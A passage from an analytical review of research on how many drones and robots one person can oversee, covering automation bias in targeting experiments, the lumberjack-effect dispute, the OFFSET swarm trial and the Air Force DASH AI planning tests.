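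This result is a problem for the economy-of-force analogy, which implies that routine tasks should be heavily automated while a person stays closely involved in the important ones. Calhoun's experiments suggest that mixing high and low levels of automation can itself cause confusion, at least when one task leads directly into the next. The experiments compared only low and high levels, so a smaller difference might cause less confusion. They also do not show that two unrelated tasks, such as monitoring fuel and approving an attack, would interfere in the same way.

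People also differ in the oversight they choose. In one of the Air Force experiments, operators could change the automation level for inspecting images whenever they liked. Highly extraverted people tended to choose veto, while less extraverted people chose approval. This finding doesn't show that either group performed better with the level they chose.

### Monitoring is easier than directing

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, repeatedly redesigned a display for five experienced operators of military drones, who had to notice technical faults. At first the operators compared 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and when they had five to watch they could not imagine adding a sixth. Once software flagged abnormal readings and the screen showed every aircraft at once, they spotted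 most faults within about five seconds and did equally well with ten aircraft. With a single status icon per aircraft and an alert for any that left its route, they managed 15 to 17.

The researchers next added graphs that showed how each reading had changed over time. Operators then found the cause of a fault within five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But they gave so much attention to finding causes that they could supervise only 10 aircraft, down from 17. The number one person can supervise therefore depends on whether the job is to notice a fault or to explain it. The same five people tested every design, with at least a month between rounds, so practice may account for some of the gains.

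Directing the aircraft's cameras and missions was much harder. Another ten experienced operators tried to keep a moving vehicle in view in a simulated city. With two linked drones, they kept the camera locked on it 42% of the time, compared with 31% with one. Without being told to, they often set one camera to a wide view and used the other for close-ups. The researchers then gave them three drones and three jobs: guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning the shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the end. With better tools and a less varied mission, single operators later managed three drones but not four.

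### When the number of machines changes

Most experiments keep the number of machines fixed during a mission, although real drones break down, run out of fuel or join late. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes affect the operator. The researchers recruited 34 people online, 16 for one study and 18 for another. Participants watched seven-second clips of a flock of simulated drones in four colors crossing a map. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip. After the clip, participants named the missing drone's color, with about a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

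In the study with 16 people, clips contained 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. For a given number of drones, people generally rated the workload at least as high if the number had just fallen (from 12 to ten, for example) as if it had stayed the same, and the same or lower if it had just risen. The direction of the change had little effect on accuracy.

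The 18 people in the other study watched clips of 8 to 24 drones, with the number changing by 4 to 16. After changes of four, workload ratings followed much the same pattern as before. After changes of eight or more, that pattern disappeared, but an effect on accuracy appeared. People were less accurate after a large increase, and more accurate after a large decrease, than when the number stayed the same.

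Hunt and colleagues suggest that effort lingers after a small decrease in the number of drones, while a large change resets the operator's state of mind. However, they had predicted that larger changes would push workload ratings further from the baseline, and they proposed the reset only after the ratings moved closer to it. Rating habits could also produce the pattern. Someone who has just given 12 drones a 5 may also give 10 drones a 5 because the clips look so alike. That would make ratings too high after a small decrease and too low after a small increase, even if no effort lingered.

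The drop in accuracy would matter more in practice, since it implies that an operator who suddenly receives eight more drones becomes less reliable just as the mission expands. Hunt and colleagues recommend adding drones gradually and, where possible, removing them in larger groups. But they report no significance tests, and they point out that software could do most of this monitoring in a real system. The operator would then spend more time assigning tasks and solving unfamiliar problems, which seven-second clips do not test.

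### Sharing machines between operators

Adding a second person is the most direct way to increase the attention available for overseeing machines, but two people have to coordinate. Whetten and colleagues asked 48 young adults to clear simulated buildings of explosives, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six robots that searched for bombs, and others also had eight that swept for mines. Both members of a pair could command any robot, and a robot with conflicting orders followed the latest one.

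Over 20 minutes with six robots, people working alone found five bombs on average and pairs found about seven. With all 14 robots, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5. Whetten and colleagues attribute the second person's very small contribution to mine clearing to the task itself, because most of the mines lay around the entrances to buildings, and once operators had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and mattered less.

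The second person made a much bigger difference to workload. With 14 robots, people in pairs reported 27% less time pressure than those working alone, and each answered 42% more of the questions that a simulated commander sent during the mission. They had spare attention but little useful work to use it on. Pairs also found more mines when one member ran most of the mine-sweepers (a correlation of 0.89). The correlation comes from fewer than 16 pairs, and more than half of all pairs in the experiment were married couples, who may coordinate more easily than colleagues.

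Porat and colleagues also compared teams with single operators, using people with years of military experience. Three operators sharing three drones missed 1% of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, while one operator with three drones and some extra software tools missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator. The team also took 13 minutes to get the mission running steadily, while the single operator took three and a half. Tripling the staff to catch two more vehicles in every hundred makes sense only if a miss has very serious consequences. With four operators and four drones, the team spent much of its time talking about who was doing what.

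Software may reduce this coordination work. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* reports a recent experiment in which 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, alternating between missions with and without software that signaled when to switch tasks and let the team divide the work flexibly. Performance relative to workload was better with the software, though the benefit varied by role and team. This measure can improve because people perform better or because they work less hard, so the result does not show that the teams could have handled more machines.

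### Why the limits differ

The published limits range from one machine to 15:

| Mission | What the operator handled | Limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying small reconnaissance drones | Route and camera | 1, or 2 with reliable automation | Cummings and colleagues |
| Guarding a building by live video | Cameras and mission | 3 | Porat and colleagues |
| Retrieving objects from a maze | Goals, rerouting and pickup | 4 to 6 | Crandall and Cummings |
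| Attacking air defenses | Schedule and attacks | 5 | Cummings and colleagues |
| Searching with flying munitions | High-level goals | 8 | Cummings and colleagues |
| Redirecting missiles in flight | Choice of target | 12 | Cummings and colleagues |
| Monitoring the health of drones | Alerts and status | 15 | Porat and colleagues |

Much of this range comes from differences in what the operator has to control. Cummings and colleagues divide control of an aircraft into three nested loops: keeping it stable in flight, steering it along a route, and managing the mission. The inner loops have to come first, because an aircraft that crashes can't complete its mission. An operator who must steer has little attention left for anything else, whereas the missile operators only had to choose targets. The result with eight flying munitions depended on vehicles that could find targets and coordinate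 by themselves, which no system in service could do when the review appeared in 2007.

Commands that cover a longer stretch of work also require less attention. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experimental control that lets an operator sketch a drone's path for the near future, usually in less than a minute. They estimate that this would take 90% less attention than flying the same path by hand. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (2011), a review of several experiments, found that operators detected and located targets better when software planned the robots' paths, although the timing of their actions suggested that they were slightly less aware of where the robots were. This trade-off seems better suited to finding targets than to work in which the operator may suddenly have to drive a robot out of danger.

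Reliability matters because an operator has to check software that makes mistakes. An operator could feasibly oversee two of the reconnaissance drones in the table, rather than one, only if the automation was reliable. In the Air Force routing experiment, checking took so long that more automation slowed people down.

Porat and colleagues note that operators in earlier studies handled four or five vehicles under approval, and that the number rose sharply only under veto. But the studies with high numbers also used missiles and munitions that needed little steering or camera work. Comparing them with studies of camera drones therefore cannot show whether operators handled more vehicles because of veto or because the job was easier.

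These studies define the limit in different ways. In the maze experiment it is the team size with the best average score, and in the missile experiment it is the largest number tested before performance dropped. Some of the other figures are the researchers' estimates. A designer who needs an operator to catch nearly every error should expect a lower limit than any of these methods would give.

### Volunteers in simulators

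Simulated missions are short. Crandall and Cummings ran theirs for eight minutes, and the three-drone missions that seven of Porat's ten operators could not manage lasted four. Such experiments cannot show how operators perform in the sixth hour of a night shift. The operators with paper checklists called the work exhausting after less than an hour.

Volunteers in a simulator lose points when they make a mistake, while a real operator may kill the wrong person or fail to protect a friendly unit. Fear could make operators check each request for longer, which would reduce the number of machines they can handle, or make them rush and miss errors. Experiments with games and scores can't reliably show which effect would be stronger.

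A capable enemy would also try to make the operator's job harder, for example by sending decoys toward several drones at once or by jamming a radio link when the operator was already busy. Porat and colleagues, by contrast, put eight events into each three-drone mission and made sure that no two happened at the same time. The limits in the table are therefore weak evidence of how many machines a person could oversee under deliberate attack.

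Whetten's volunteers had 20 to 30 minutes of training, and Hunt's had a five-minute video and a short practice session. Professionals who know their equipment would probably manage more machines. Since experience raises the limit while fatigue and enemy action lower it, nobody can turn a laboratory figure into a staffing level by applying a standard safety margin.

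## Laboratory experiments on human decisions when the machine is wrong

An operator who keeps up with every request may still decide badly when the machine is wrong. The machine may give poor advice on a decision that the operator makes, or it may stop working, so that the operator has to take over its job. Researchers mostly study these two situations in separate experiments.

### Errors of omission and commission

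*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking other evidence. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. The coast operator makes this error if a smugglers' boat crosses the video in plain sight and the operator does nothing because no drone sent a request. In an error of commission, a person acts on the automation's wrong guidance, as the operator would by approving the pursuit of a boat with fishing nets visible on its deck.

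A wrong approval does not always show bias. If the video is too blurred to judge and the software is usually right, following the software is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are.

An approval rule does not protect against errors of omission, because software that misses a boat sends no request for approval. Experiments also leave these errors out, because showing people wrong advice is much easier than measuring what they overlook when they get no advice.

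### Changing one's mind about a target

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians on uncertain visual evidence and to decide whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion. It disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no information about the target. When it disagreed, people reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

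The robot's form had little effect on how much people trusted it. People trusted a robot in the room no more than one on a screen. In another experiment, they trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots only modestly more than the least humanlike.

Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time alone receives random advice from a machine and switches in 60% of the cases where the advice contradicts their answer. In those cases, the person keeps a right answer 28% of the time and changes a wrong answer to a right one 18% of the time. Their accuracy in these cases therefore falls from 70% to 46%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The person's mistake was to assume that the advice was informative. If the machine had identified targets accurately, the same willingness to switch might have helped.

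Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among future army officers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the cadet answered, and the cadet could then switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

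Two of the three researchers had already run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that sample, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew more judged it more accurately. To compare the cadets with similar civilians, the researchers selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the visible features. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so this error was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

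The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians did little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

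The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's description than to whether it was an AI or a person. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. In a real system it might be, but in this experiment the "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. Cadets who trusted it more were relying on a label, and a misleading label would have affected them in the same way.

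The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. Their comparison covers 516 cadet trials, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with an AI adviser. The 45% therefore seems to include many trials in which people's first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had no reason to switch, and it does not show that people reject nearly half of the correct advice they get.

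### Deadlines and the order of advice

An operator with no time to examine the video may go along with the machine, or may stick with a first impression because reconsidering takes longer. The West Point experiment does not settle which is more likely, because the researchers varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, and they report no separate effect for the shorter limit. The cadets' low error rate does suggest that people with only a few seconds don't always defer to a machine.

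In both experiments, people formed their own judgments before they received the advice. An operator with an approval queue usually sees the machine's recommendation first, so they have no earlier judgment to defend and may never form an independent view. The West Point error rates could therefore understate errors in approval work.

Real machines are also right far more often than the advisers in these experiments. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software may therefore leave people less able to catch its remaining mistakes.

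### Military personnel who distrust AI

The largest recent experiments with serving personnel found strong algorithm aversion and no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Their aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

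In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, but argues that legal scholars too often assume automation bias without evidence.

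A lower approval rate shows that people trusted the AI less, but not that they trusted it too little, since extra doubt was sensible if the system was less reliable than an experienced officer. The extra detail would have improved decisions only if it helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. If it made every recommendation more convincing, people would have approved more wrong strikes as well.

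The setting also differed from an operator's daily work. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the three researchers' project as an experimental survey. Survey respondents can give each case more thought than an operator with a growing queue. To illustrate the difference in scale, Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. At that rate, officers would receive as many targets from the system every two days as the analysts find in a year. Even if the officers were stricter with each AI recommendation, they might approve far more strikes overall.

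People's accounts of their own reasoning also suggest distrust. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned whether an algorithm could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant in this group mentioned following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, such as saving more lives. But these accounts are weak evidence against automation bias, because people who adopt a machine's answer can easily find a reason for it afterward and may believe that reason led them to it.

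*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labels people, vehicles and buildings on a screen. The labels had no significant effect on their choices, at least in fairly simple scenes where people were confident in what they saw. The researchers conclude that both alarm about such software and hope that it will make soldiers' decisions more ethical may be premature.

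People may defer to a machine mainly when they have little other evidence. Holbrook's participants had uncertain evidence and deferred to the machine. The cadets could check visible features against a guide and mostly kept their own answers, and the labels hardly affected the Australian participants, who trusted their own eyes. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but if it is right, it matters for oversight, because an operator with 20 seconds and a blurred image is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. The Israeli results suggest that the stakes matter too, since people were most wary of the AI when a strike would cause the most harm.

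These experiments don't show how people respond to a current AI model that can argue for its advice. The West Point adviser was only a label on advice the researchers had written in advance. A system that explains its advice fluently and answers questions might be more persuasive when it is wrong, or it might reveal its mistakes.

### When people and machines do better together

Even a reviewer who is neither too trusting nor too skeptical may add nothing to a good machine's performance. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

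When people outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to produce better results than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make results worse. Combining them also hurt performance on decisions, while results were better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text.

A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to use advice. Douer and Meyer's weaker students fit this explanation, because they too often overruled a classifier that was better than they were.

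Given these averages, designers should test whether a reviewer improves accuracy before adding one for that purpose. The averages don't justify removing the reviewer from every decision that a machine makes more accurately, because most experiments count all errors equally, while the break-even rule gives some errors more weight than others.

### Taking over after a failure

A person who must take over when a machine suddenly stops doing the work has a harder task than a reviewer, who at least sees each recommendation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known theory about what happens then. According to the theory, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results and reduces workload while everything works, but makes results worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after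 the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The tasks and measurements varied so much that the researchers used only rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

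Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether the more automated one of the pair also has the higher result:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ total number of pairs

Suppose people perform worst with low automation, better with high automation and best with medium automation. Two of the three pairs agree with the pattern "more automation, better performance", and the pair of medium and high disagrees. Tau is therefore (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. It would be 1 if performance rose at every step and −1 if it fell at every step. The researchers used a version that allows for ties, and then averaged tau across the experiments:

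| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation made no difference. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the benefit in normal operation is very clear, the harm after a failure is reasonably clear, and the loss of awareness is borderline.

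The fall in workload is the least certain of the four. The published test statistic for workload is −1.284, which with 12 experiments corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, not 0.056. Results also varied widely, with more automation reducing workload in six experiments, leaving it unchanged in four, and increasing it in two. Designers therefore can't assume that automating a task will free an operator's attention.

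Tau gives the direction of an effect but not its size. If automation makes every operator slower after a failure, tau is −1 whether the delay is one second or one minute. The researchers also counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. One of the experiments had only three people in each group. An experiment that small can easily miss a real effect and pull the average toward zero.

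### Once the machine chooses the action

The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analyzing information and began to recommend or choose actions. Six of the 18 experiments compared systems that did this with systems that did not. Their average tau was 0.68 for performance in normal operation and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, which prepares them to take over.

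The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The researchers also looked for this dividing line only after seeing the main results, so the pattern, though plausible, needs a direct test.

If the pattern is real, a designer who adds an approval button to keep the operator involved may leave out the part of the work that matters most for awareness, because the machine has already chosen the action. However, approval produced the highest awareness ratings in Ruff and colleagues' experiment with up to four aircraft. Participants in that experiment rated their own awareness, and nobody had to take over the whole job after a breakdown.

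The researchers found no level of automation that gave the benefits without the risk, so they reject the common advice that a medium level is best. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where failing to take over from the automation would have serious consequences. This takes attention every day but improves performance on the rare day when the automation fails.

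### The dispute over expert operators

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such evidence could guide the design of complex workplaces. They then tested the theory in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

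Eight crews of licensed operators worked with a computerized system that helped them carry out procedures. Each crew used four versions, from fully manual to highly automated. During a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open and the automation could not continue. Closing a separate valve solved the problem, but later disturbances, including an automatic shutdown of the reactor, made the stuck valve a problem again.

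More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or reduce their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their theory properly, because the system guiding the operators kept working when the valve failed. Such an aid might well help people deal with an equipment fault. They argued that a proper test would have the aid disappear or give wrong instructions. The experiment also did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could not show whether the crews had gained anything from automation.

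The objection about the valve is only partly convincing, because automation often fails when a sensor or piece of equipment it depends on fails. The crew saw the system stop partway through a procedure and had to work out why. But the experiment does not show what happens when an aid presents a wrong instruction as certain, which is the case that matters most for someone approving a machine's recommendations.

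The two sides also disagree about how awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' answers. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. An operator might also realize only afterward what had mattered. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the problem with the stuck valve recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were not just recalling an isolated event. The researchers chose this measure because pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work.

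With only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real effect on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge this weakness, but *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to the critique, defends their skeptical conclusions. They also repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios, which greatly increased its statistical power, and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. The added data are a strong reply to the complaint about sample size, though they cannot fix a problem with what the experiment measured.

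The operators said that more automation made them feel less involved and made it harder to cooperate with the system. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight because they addressed the disputed question most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Both explanations are possible, since experts can often sense that they are close to losing control before their performance drops, but people also tend to complain about new equipment.

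The argument continued in 2024, when defenders of the lumberjack effect pointed out that every scenario involved a stuck valve, so crews would have expected one after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the solution was still far from obvious and that some crews never found it. Defenders also argued that automation can raise awareness when it frees people to look around, but that this benefit disappears when other tasks compete for their attention. Jamieson and Skraaning said their crews did have other problems to handle at the same time.

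Researchers also disagree about what would refute the lumberjack effect. If it means only that more automation makes a bad outcome after a failure more likely, one experiment that doesn't find the effect does not disprove it. Jamieson and Skraaning see it as a general prediction that should hold in realistic work, and they want its supporters either to demonstrate it there or to limit the claim. The available evidence settles little. In one experiment, 20 experienced air traffic controllers did better with an aid when it was reliable. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

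Accidents show that even expert pilots can lose track of automation. But a collection of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots took over successfully, so it cannot show whether more automation makes failure more likely. Laboratory experiments do test this, but mostly with students. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the same effect cannot be assumed in trained crews, and Wickens and colleagues have shown that one simulator study is not enough to dismiss it.

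### Rare failures and failures with a pattern

Most experiments on automation failure include several failures in one session. People often miss the first but detect later ones better, because they have learned that the system can fail. Operators of highly reliable equipment may work for months without seeing a failure, so their response to the first one matters most. Averaging results across several failures therefore probably makes people look better prepared than they would be on the job.

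The failures in these experiments also tend to be random, which could make people look worse than they would be at work. An experienced drone operator may know that the software confuses boats with waves in rough seas, and so could watch less closely in calm weather and more closely when the wind rises. Volunteers can't learn such a pattern when the errors come at random.

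## Field trials of one operator with many machines and of AI planning aids

The highest limit in the laboratory studies was about 15 machines per person. In November 2021, two teams of engineers each put one person in command of a swarm several times that size in a mock town at the US Army's Fort Campbell. The exercise was the last of six in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's trial and concludes that a single human can.

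### A swarm in a mock town

The swarm consisted of small rovers and drones that cost less than $4,000 each. It had to search the town for information, locate a "high-value target" and secure it. Some of the robots were simulated, but they appeared on the commander's display beside the real ones and took the same commands.

The commander could not see the robots directly and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander used two hand controllers to turn, move and enlarge the model, and could point at a robot to see its battery level, equipment, current task and planned route.

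The team did much of the work before the mission, writing a plan made up of tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, and testing it in the simulator. During the mission, the commander started each part of the plan with one signal. Software chose nearby robots with the right cameras, and the robots found their own routes and flew home when their batteries ran low. If the search turned something up, the commander could issue new tactics. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

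Two people took turns commanding the swarm. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so a newly trained soldier would probably do worse. Operating the swarm also took a crew of other team members, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed on commands, and told the commander which plans and tactics to issue.

The figure of 100 robots for one person in this exercise depends partly on simulated robots. On November 16, when visitors came to watch, the team had 91 real robots ready, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated robots, the commander deployed 103 different robots. The shift with the most real robots, 140, had both commanders working at once.

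### Estimating the commanders' workload

The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into separate scores for mental, physical, speech and auditory workload. It added a value for visual workload and combined all five with equal weights into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

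Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. Overload took up about half an hour out of 17 hours and occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. Adams and colleagues give the overload share as 3.2%, but they seem to have divided by the number of normal estimates instead of all estimates.

This percentage is quite uncertain. A swarm commander's work is mostly visual, but an eye tracker didn't fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average visual score from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. That score didn't rise when the display got crowded, so the software may have missed some overload. It may also have counted overload that didn't exist, because stress raised the commanders' heart rates and inflated their physical scores. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the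 gaps with random values in a realistic range. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 on a 100-point scale, while the software's estimates averaged 47.

On the visitors' day, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload, compared with 5% afterward. Robots were blocking each other's paths over the launch area. The commander would normally have let them sort this out themselves, but stepped in early because people were watching. The highest score of the exercise came a few minutes into that shift, as the commander tried to work out which robots were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or were out of action.

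The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, while the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated robots. The failing system was thus harder on the commander than a working one with three times as many robots.

One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the robots. On shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the software would assign either kind. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area, so the commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand. Both commanders said that choosing individual robots added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks.

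When the two commanders worked together, they divided the town into an eastern and a western half. One said this lowered the workload, while the other said it raised the workload because they had to talk more and sometimes couldn't tell which of them had caused something near the boundary. The researchers had sensor data only for the first commander, whose scores stayed in the normal range throughout.

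### Commanding groups of robots

The OFFSET result is consistent with the much lower limits from the laboratory. The fan-out model assumes the operator attends to machines one at a time, while an OFFSET commander could start dozens of robots with a few signals. The opening plan on the visitors' day contained only eight tactics. If the commander had needed ten seconds to approve each of the 74 robots sent out, the approvals would have taken more than 12 minutes, and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. When commanders had to choose robots individually, they quickly ran out of attention, as the model predicts.

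The commanders also never had to decide whether someone was an enemy. DARPA put up printed tags, similar to QR codes, to represent enemies, civilians, explosives and clues. A robot's camera read the tag, and the software looked up its meaning in a table. This let the teams concentrate on making their swarms larger. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognize real objects would make more mistakes, which could add to the commander's workload.

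In earlier exercises, the program tried using live video to let the commander check what a robot had found. But the pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them, and robots inside buildings lost contact altogether. Someone who had to confirm each target under these conditions would face a queue of requests, often with little evidence for judging them.

The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can delegate movement and search to a large group of robots, but very weak evidence about supervising attacks. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but do not say how many targets the swarm found, missed or wrongly attacked, so a commander with a normal workload score could still have overlooked serious errors.

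The second team, led by the defense company Northrop Grumman, reported a higher number, with one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). The paper cites a 2016 project in which two people controlled 50 drones. The second team's user also gave high-level commands to groups, using gestures that worked on a laptop, touchscreen or headset.

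The main technical difference was the radio network. The second team's vehicles could pass messages directly to each other, while the first team's messages all went through a central station. Network failures caused the first team's commanders a lot of trouble, so the network's design may affect an operator's workload as much as the display does. The figure of 174 shows that the equipment could carry one person's commands to that many vehicles. Oversight requires more than that, and the figure does not show how hard the user worked or whether the user would have noticed a vehicle doing something wrong.

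### AI planning aids in the DASH experiments

The OFFSET team wrote its plans in advance, when it had time to test them. The US Air Force has been testing whether software can help people plan during a battle. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) brought military personnel and software developers together in Las Vegas in 2025.

The task in DASH-2, held that summer, was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

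So many solutions are useful only if software sorts them, because a person spending ten seconds on each of 6,000 would need nearly 17 hours. In practice, a commander will see only the few options the software ranks highest. A commander who approves one of them has reviewed only a tiny fraction of the solutions. The ranking rule may need more scrutiny than the individual recommendations, and people can examine it before the battle starts.

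In DASH-3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and software tools each produced whole courses of action, such as how to carry out an airstrike, reroute aircraft after an attack on their base, or protect a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

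Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the human participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The organizers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare, and put them under time pressure. Participants had to read about 20 pages of new material before starting, and they often forgot or misremembered details.

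The 97% figure also comes from just one of the six companies' tools. That company had carefully reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Comparing the best tool with the people's overall result overstates the software's advantage, since the best human team presumably did better than 48%. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

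Even so, the gap is large, and some of the handicaps are realistic because people at war are often tired, facing unfamiliar problems and short of time to read. The experiment shows that well-prepared software can beat hurried people at this step. It is still unknown whether the software would beat an experienced staff working on a familiar problem.

### Checking a better planner

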